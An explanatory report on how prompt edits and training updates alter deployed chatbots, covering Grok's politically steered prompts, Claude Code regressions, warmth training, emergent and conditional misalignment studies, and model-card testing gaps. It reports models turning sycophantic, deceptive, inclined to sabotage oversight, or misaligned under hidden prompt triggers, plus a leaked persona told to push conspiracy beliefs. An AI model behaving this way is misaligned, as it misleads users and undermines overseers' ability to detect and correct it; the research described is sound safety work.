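In September 2025, the New York Times used the published prompts to analyze how Grok's political answers had changed. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. The results came from thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025).

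This design isolates the effect of the instructions. If they change while the model stays the same, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the instructions.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A short instruction such as "be politically incorrect" can therefore shift answers on many subjects, but not always in the direction its author wants.

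One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

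Right after the antisemitic posts, an initial update shifted Grok's answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" under the July 8 prompt, but under the July 11 prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and claimed there are two. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

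Another example comes from WBUR's interview with Kate Conger, one of the Times reporters. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk has often raised. The order of events suggests his complaint led to the change, though it can't show which instruction was responsible.

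The Times also ran the questions on a business version of Grok that did not use these prompts. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant came mainly from the prompts. It also means that a tester who used only the API would have missed the slanted answers people on X were seeing.

The method can only recreate prompts that the reporters had, and xAI never published the lines it blamed for July 8. It also can't detect changes to the weights, because it uses whatever model the API provides at the time of the test. The 41 questions are about politics, so they provide little evidence about other risks, such as how Grok responds to someone in a mental health crisis.

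### What the public prompts can and cannot show

GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file, so readers can see which words xAI added or removed, and when it published the change. On July 15, 2025, xAI announced that it had fixed two problems in Grok 4, its new model. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme about itself. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) traced both fixes to specific edits. One added the instruction "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The surname problem shows that an old failure can return through search results after xAI has removed the instructions behind it.

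A public copy of the prompt doesn't prove that the same text is running on the servers. In May, heise found that the versions xAI released contained mostly technical instructions and no sign of an attempt to influence content, so readers still could not see the edit that had caused the trouble. In late August 2025, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's live prompt and published them only later, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

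The collection also had gaps. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was leaking instructions for characters such as a romantic companion, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's instructions were to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. SourcePulse's list of the published templates doesn't mention these characters. Even a complete set of prompts would leave out the software that assembles them, the filters around the model and any change to the weights.

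By late 2026, the collection of prompts was badly out of date. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025 shows that the prompts were last updated on September 2. A copy from September 2026, by which time the company was calling itself SpaceXAI, gives the last update as November 18, 2025, though other projects on the page had been updated in September 2026. The company had released at least three new versions of Grok in those ten months, and it is very likely that at least one came with a new prompt.

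*System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, includes prompts for Grok 4.2, a newer model than any in xAI's own collection. But extracted prompts are less reliable than published ones. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later noted that this could have been a display bug, or that Grok might have found the regular version's prompt through a search. In April 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing its chatbots' system prompts, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI.

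### What xAI's safety documents covered

None of the three incidents can be compared with a system card, because xAI doesn't appear to have published one for the models involved. Grok 3 was the current model in February and May. xAI later described Grok 4.1 as an update to both Grok 3 and Grok 4, but referred readers only to Grok 4's card. The bot was probably still running Grok 3 on July 8, since Grok 4 launched the next day, and Grok 4 had no card at that point either. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless".

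xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. It describes the system prompt as the main safeguard against deception, political bias and similar tendencies. With a refusal policy in the prompt, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's tests. A reader should therefore treat these results as valid only while that text stays in place, and xAI had just spent a summer rewriting its prompts every few days.

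The card includes a test of political bias. xAI asked Grok paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model scored the difference in tone between the two answers as 0 (none), 0.5 (some) or 1 (significant). Grok 4 averaged 0.36. That average could come from a significant difference in 36 percent of the pairs and none in the rest, or from some difference in 72 percent and none in the rest. xAI wrote that adding the system prompt sharply reduced the bias, but did not give the score without the prompt.

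xAI explained that bias matters because Grok runs on X, where it could affect public debate. Yet it reported the score only for the API. The Times's experiment suggests that this was the wrong place to look, since the API version without xAI's political instructions was much more neutral than the one on X.

Later cards dropped the bias test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) does state that xAI tested the model with its production system prompt. In it, xAI also acknowledges that earlier cards reported refusal results for English requests only, although it had presented the test as covering six languages. The sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 and 0.23 for the two settings of Grok 4.1. The accompanying text states only that training the model to be less sycophantic reduces its sycophancy.

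API customers may also get instructions they did not write. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed passage that xAI places at the start of the system prompt to remind the model of its safety policy.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, has the most relevant result for prompt edits. xAI used an automated tool to put the model in detailed scenarios and measure how often it cooperated with misuse. When the system prompt itself encouraged misuse, Grok 4 went along in 16 percent of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20 percent and Grok 4.20 in 32 percent. xAI calls this a side effect of better instruction-following. The same skill helps when the prompt contains safety rules, but it means that a bad edit could now do more damage than it would have in 2025. On the other hand, a simpler test in the same card, in which xAI put attacks on the model's refusals into the system prompt,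 found no violations.

Grok 4.20 did better on some other measures. It validated users' delusions in 2 percent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 8 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI tests for sycophancy and deception partly because its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) treats them as tendencies that could make a loss of control more likely.

The two most recent cards put more emphasis on capabilities, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 12, 2026) both give describing them as their primary purpose. The Grok 4.6 card still reports several safety regressions from Grok 4.5. Dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67 to 1.90 percent, and failures in conversations about self-harm rose from 0.50 to 0.84 percent. The card lists neutrality among the things its behavior tests cover, but the tests measure only honesty and sycophancy.

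The Grok 4.6 card is better than the early ones in two ways. It has a dated list of revisions, which shows that SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results on August 17 but does not give the earlier figures. The card also came out before the model reached X or the consumer apps, where the company planned to add it later. But the company ran many of the tests in Grok Build, its tool for programmers, and the card does not include the prompt that the bot on X would use.

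On October 7, 2026, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Some answers under the Grok name would then come from a model that no Grok card covers, and Anthropic's card for Claude would not cover the instructions that Musk's company adds.

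## How can a small change alter behavior widely and still pass the tests?

Adding one sentence of instructions or training on a few thousand examples can affect a model's answers on almost any subject, because every reply depends on the same prompt and weights. Developers test for unwanted effects before they release such a change, but the tests often find nothing. Anthropic has described in detail how this happened with a prompt in its programming tool. Most of the evidence on changes to the weights comes from experiments in which researchers retrained models and measured the results.

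### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, Claude reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. From early March 2026, users complained that Claude's work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long Claude works through a problem before it acts. On high, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic knew from internal tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the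 setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can later refer back to why it made an edit. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug in the change instead deleted earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' own use of the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

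Anthropic described these idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's account. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in ones he had recently started.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The line told Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. A tool call is a request to do something outside the conversation, such as open a file or run a command. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran.

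After the complaints, Anthropic tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the line limiting length lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, four days after adding it. It did not explain why a limit on length would hurt programming. One plausible reason is that Claude's text between steps becomes part of its input for the next step, so the limit left it with less of its earlier reasoning to work from.

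InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* reports that none of these changes altered a model's weights or affected customers who called the models through the API. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day it added the new line, so anyone who switched to that model received new weights and new instructions together.

The 3 percent drop was in coding quality. Anthropic reported no results on harmful requests, honesty or risky actions for any of the three changes, so there is no evidence that Claude became less safe. Anthropic also did not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks in it, or say whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3 percent of the earlier score. Still, a harmless-looking line could weaken a safety behavior in the same way and pass every test the developer ran.

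### Different users, different symptoms

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times. The lower reasoning default applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from early March, the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and the length limit also applied to Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation" and that at first it could hardly tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

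Many Anthropic employees were using internal builds for testing new features, not the version customers had. Two unrelated experiments also hid the caching bug. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed Claude's reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, gave a clearer picture than individual complaints by analyzing 6,852 of her own session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. InfoQ noted that these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims. InfoQ also quoted a commenter who objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

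Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and told its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. For any change that could make Claude less capable, it will add more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the change runs for a while before wider release. It also said more employees would use the exact public build.

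The broader evaluations directly address the length limit, since that is how Anthropic eventually found the drop. They might not have caught the caching bug, which appeared only after someone had left a session for an hour. Having staff use the public build would help more with that. But these promises concern the quality of one product, and Anthropic did not commit to running safety tests for each prompt change or to publishing the results.

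More changes of this kind will probably follow, because computing power is expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connected Anthropic's changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Anthropic said it made the first two changes because of long waits, though both also reduced the computation used per session, at least as designed.

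### Training a model to be warmer

Personality training changes the weights, so it is harder to undo than a prompt edit, and its side effects can be less obvious.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a model friendlier also makes it less accurate. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's responses more warmly, with more empathy, informality and validation, while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama.

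The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers. They used 500 questions each on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average rise of 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. Even a rise of 7.43 points is substantial, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent depending on the task.

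The difference grew when users seemed vulnerable. When users expressed sadness along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was 11 points higher when users stated a wrong answer as their own belief, so warmth training had made the models more sycophantic. Training on a friendlier style was enough to cause this, without the reward for users' approval that OpenAI used in GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

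Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible:

- They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so further training alone did not explain the errors.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained more errors. After adjusting for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points.
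- They also left the weights alone and put instructions to be warm into the system prompt. This produced a similar loss of accuracy, but it was smaller and less consistent across models and tasks.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the small Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer that checked only these three things would have approved four of the five models.

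The size of the effect in commercial products is uncertain. It may be smaller than in the experiment, because developers may use more sophisticated training that also rewards accuracy, and few real messages may combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question. It could be larger in companion chatbots, whose developers may train on more emotional conversations than the varied, everyday ones the researchers used. The experiment resembles a routine update more closely than most research on side effects does, because making a model friendlier is a normal product goal and the training data contained no deliberately harmful answers.

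### Goblins from a personality setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect of personality training that the company traced in unusual detail. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

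The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward signal meant to encourage that style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, it found that the signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it.

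OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers became training examples for later models. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the goblin mentions.

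This happened in OpenAI's normal production training, so it is good evidence that a trait rewarded in one setting can reach users who never chose that setting. It does not show that harmful traits spread as easily. A strange word is easy to count, and users noticed it, but OpenAI still took several months to find the source.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterward, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

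They also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misbehavior in their tests. The researchers suggested that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered, since giving insecure code to a teacher who asks for it does not imply malice.

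Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one of these fields led to broad misbehavior, but correct answers did not. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

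To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues compared activity inside the model before and after the training. One pattern became much more active. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Artificially increasing this activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the retrained models behave better. The training examples seem to have strengthened a general villainous persona already in the model, along with the habit of giving bad car advice. Other researchers emphasize different causes, including the training process itself, and the question remains open.

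The effect was also easy to reverse, at least on the tests Wang and colleagues used. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misbehavior to zero.

### Misbehavior that standard questions do not trigger

A later experiment raises doubts about such repairs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the usual test questions. The rate rose to 25 percent when the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to format its answers as Python code, as in the training examples. Models trained with only 5 percent insecure code also gave misaligned answers under this prompt.

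In another test, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair the insecure-code model afterward by training it further on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned. Such training is worthwhile, but a clean result on the standard questions doesn't prove that it removed the problem completely.

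In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious assistant, a technique meant to tie the bad behavior to that prompt. They tested the model with other prompts, including one almost identical to two of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. Those lines were about offending the politically correct and reflecting the tone of a post. The retrained model misbehaved especially often under this prompt, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. Nothing suggests that xAI trained Grok this way. But the experiment shows that a prompt that is harmless with one set of weights can be harmful with another, so a developer has to test the prompt again when the weights change.

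### How similar are these experiments to a routine update?

Most of these experiments use data that no developer would choose for a product. Every answer in the insecure-code set is bad, the set covers a single subject, and the researchers train on nothing else. A routine update mixes many kinds of data, most of them good. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial.

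More realistic conditions have produced weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues trained on data written by people, broad misbehavior appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model they rewarded for cheating on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Even the top-rated answers caused some broad misbehavior, and the most downvoted answers caused more.

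The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are scored. In *Position*, a critique of this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers using different versions of the AI judge and different rules for borderline scores. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of the reported effect may therefore come from training on unusual data rather than harmful data.

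Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no increase in misbehavior. So the effect is real, and training on good answers does not usually cause it. They also found that two models with the same overall score could misbehave in very different ways.

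The amount of harmful training data is a poor guide to the risk. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 percent of a harmful dataset led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while a different 5 percent led to only 20 percent. A developer that checks a random sample of its training data could easily miss the examples that contribute most to misalignment.

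These studies suggest that broad misbehavior is a realistic possibility when an update includes a flawed reward signal or a batch of bad answers, but they do not establish how often routine updates cause it. OpenAI's goblin case shows that flawed reward signals do get into production. Training models to be warmer seems the more immediate concern, since companies do it on purpose.

### Why the tests miss these effects

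Developers mostly write tests for failures they already know about. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before April 2025 and presumably none for goblins. Anthropic's first set of evaluations for the length limit did not include the one that later showed the drop. Developers can add a test after each incident, but it will only guard against the same problem happening again.

Changes also interact. Anthropic wrote that the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", and OpenAI suspected a similar interaction among GPT-4o's reward signals. If an update contains ten changes, testing each one separately takes ten tests, but there are 45 pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations. Testing the complete update covers the combination that users will receive, but it does not identify which changes caused a problem, and it has to be repeated whenever the developer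 changes the prompt or the model.

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few of them. Suppose a change affects 5 percent of conversations and doubles the rate of bad answers in them from 2 to 4 percent. The overall rate rises only from 2 to 2.1 percent. A developer would need about 315,000 conversations from each version to detect that reliably. If it knew which conversations the change affected, it would need only about 1,140 of them from each version.

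### How many prompts a test needs

Random variation alone makes small changes hard to detect. Suppose the old version of a model answers safely 97 percent of the time and the new version 94 percent. That drop of three percentage points doubles the rate of unsafe answers, from 3 to 6 percent.

The usual standards for such a comparison are a 5 percent significance level, which means a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real. With a separate, independent set of prompts for each version, the number needed per version is approximately:

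n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For 0.97 and 0.94, the bracket is 0.0291 + 0.0564 = 0.0855 and the squared difference is 0.0009. The test therefore needs about 750 prompts per version, or 1,500 in total. With only 100 prompts per version, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting that unsafe answers had doubled from 3% to 6%.

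The same formula gives these approximate figures for other changes:

| Measure | Old version | New version | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 97% | 94% | 750 |
| Safe answers | 99% | 98% | 2,300 |
| Coding tasks solved | 70% | 67% | 3,800 |
| Rare harmful answers | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The row for coding uses invented rates, but it suggests why a test with a few hundred tasks could miss a drop of 3 points. Developers need fewer prompts if they give both versions the same ones and compare the answers pair by pair. Asking the same few questions many times helps less. The standard test for emergent misalignment asks eight questions 100 times each. This gives 800 answers but covers only eight situations, and Zhang and colleagues found that the effect varies considerably from one question to another.

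Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A developer that runs 40 independent tests on an unchanged model should expect about two at the 5 percent significance level. Staff who are used to false alarms may dismiss a real one unless they repeat the test with new prompts.

Rare behaviors take far more prompts to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, the chance that it never does so in n independent answers is 0.9999ⁿ, so a developer needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. A test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 10 percent chance. A product that gives 10 million answers a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

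These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what users send. If a behavior appears only in certain conversations, adding more prompts of other kinds will not reveal it. A tester could have asked the model trained on poisonous fish recipes thousands more questions about road trips and still had no reason to ask about fishing.

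## What do developers publish when they update a released model?

OpenAI described its early updates to GPT-4o only in release notes, which are short dated entries for users on what is new in a product. By autumn 2026 it was also publishing update cards with tables of test results, some of them on the day the update went live. Several of these tables include worse scores than the previous version's, which OpenAI would probably not have mentioned in a release note. Some updates still got no card, and what a card reveals depends on which older version OpenAI compares with the new one.

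### GPT-5: results 24 days after the update

In August 2025, soon after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made the model sound warmer because users had found it too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that the model would use phrases like "good question" more often. OpenAI announced the change on X and said that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

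This was probably the August 15 version that OpenAI later compared with its October 3 update in an addendum on sensitive conversations. For the update, more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI train ChatGPT to recognize distress, respond with care and point people toward help outside the chat. OpenAI said in a companion post that it focused first on psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms.

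The results appeared 24 days after the October update and 73 days after the August version, which OpenAI had by then replaced. OpenAI acknowledged in the original GPT-5 card that it still needed better benchmarks for emotional distress. So while the August version was in use, outsiders had no good figures on how it responded to people in distress.

The delay did little harm, because OpenAI's estimates suggest that the October version was much better. Holding back the improvement until a document was ready would also have made little sense. But if the update had made the model worse, users would have gone more than three weeks without knowing.

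OpenAI closed the gap with its next release, dating the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) November 12, the day the models came out. But those models had a new version number, so readers could easily tell which card applied. That is harder when an updated model keeps its old name.

### GPT-5.6: two versions under each name

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month and states that the August versions "are distinct from, and do not replace" the earlier ones. Someone who used Sol in both ChatGPT and Codex was therefore using two different models, and needed the August card for ChatGPT and the original July card for Codex.

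The August card is long for a model update. It covers harmful requests, images, conversations about mental health, attempts to get around the model's refusals, health advice, factual errors, and dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. It is also the first OpenAI card with separate results for users under 18. On difficult conversations about eating disorders, for example, Sol scored 0.808, compared with 0.635 for the model it replaced. OpenAI's commentary on these results is confusing because it describes gains in some categories and then reports no statistically significant differences.

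OpenAI did not repeat every test on the August models. It skipped its evaluations of whether Sol could help improve AI systems because the July version had stayed below the threshold and the August version seemed about as capable. It also skipped one of three tests of advanced biological design. The model had scored below the thresholds in the other two, so under OpenAI's majority rule the third could not change the outcome. It tested hacking skills on near-final versions of the models and said it had added no new training aimed at those skills afterward. These shortcuts are reasonable, and OpenAI explains each of them, but they mean that some of the card's conclusions come from an earlier or slightly different model.

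OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. The same update gave paying customers a slider to increase the reasoning effort, but the card has no separate safety scores for the higher settings.

### A worse score on self-harm

The most serious regression in the August card is in a test of long conversations about self-harm. A simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw out a bad answer. OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies. It built the test around cases that its models already handled badly, so the scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

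| Model | Score on self-harm | Messages that broke policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.839 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.911 | 8.9% |

Sol's share of unsafe messages was three times the June model's. OpenAI described this as a statistically significant regression. Luna's score fell almost as far, but OpenAI does not comment on it in the text.

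OpenAI also tested Sol in online experiments, and it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company said it would keep monitoring the model after launch and investigate why the two kinds of tests gave different results.

One possible explanation is that simulated users push the model harder than real people do. Another is that the online experiments missed rare but serious failures. The experiments could have included enough conversations to detect such failures. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of those with a bad answer rises from 1 to 3 percent. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, OpenAI would need about 780,000 conversations with each version to detect the increase reliably, which is feasible for a service of ChatGPT's size. Recognizing the bad answers is harder, because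 nobody can read that many conversations, and an automated system that wrongly flags even a small share of ordinary ones could hide the difference.

Unlike the worrying result, the reassuring one comes without figures. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations, the rates it found or how it detected bad answers, so readers cannot check the result.

### What the choice of baseline hides

OpenAI compared Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant because ChatGPT had been using that model. This was the right comparison for judging whether ChatGPT had become worse. Sol would have looked better against GPT-5.5 Instant as first released, appearing to cut unsafe messages from 16.1 to 9.9 percent.

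However, none of the safety tables includes the July version of Sol. Without it, readers can't tell whether the August training made Sol worse at these conversations or whether the July version was already weaker than the June model. People who used the July version in Codex or ChatGPT Work also can't see how it would have scored. OpenAI did include the July version in two tests of biological design, where it scored slightly higher than the August version, so OpenAI was able to compare the two.

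The table also shows that the share of unsafe messages fell by about four fifths between the release of GPT-5.5 Instant and its June update, a bigger change than the August regression. But the card's mention of the June update links to a release note of June 24, not to another card.

For health questions, OpenAI used a different baseline. Its table has one column for GPT-5.5 Instant and none for the May or June updates. Yet The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that in June OpenAI announced better health answers from that same model and a 71 percent drop in incorrect health statements over two months. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on what clinicians ask, OpenAI reports that Sol scored 15.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant. If the older score comes from the original version, some of that gain may have reached users in June.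 But a general note in the card says that scores for older models come from their latest versions, which would suggest that the older score already includes the June update. The table doesn't show which version OpenAI used.

### GPT-6 Luna: less flattery and more errors

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model ChatGPT uses for logged-out users, for people on its free and cheapest plans, and for Plus and Pro customers only after they reach their message limit. OpenAI wanted to make answers more concise and reduce excessive flattery, according to the release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes*.

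There are good safety reasons for reducing flattery. Tom's Guide cites a Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science* in March 2026. When people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49 percent more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers, and those answers left them more convinced they were right. OpenAI also had legal reasons to act. On October 14, Arizona's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily compliant in order to keep people using it.

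OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card on the day of the update. According to Infobae (2026), the addendum shows that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures. The new version still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI presented the error rates only in a chart.

The addendum does include health scores, which appear below next to those from the August card. HealthBench Hard contains harder questions, and MentalHealthBench covers mental health situations.

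| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
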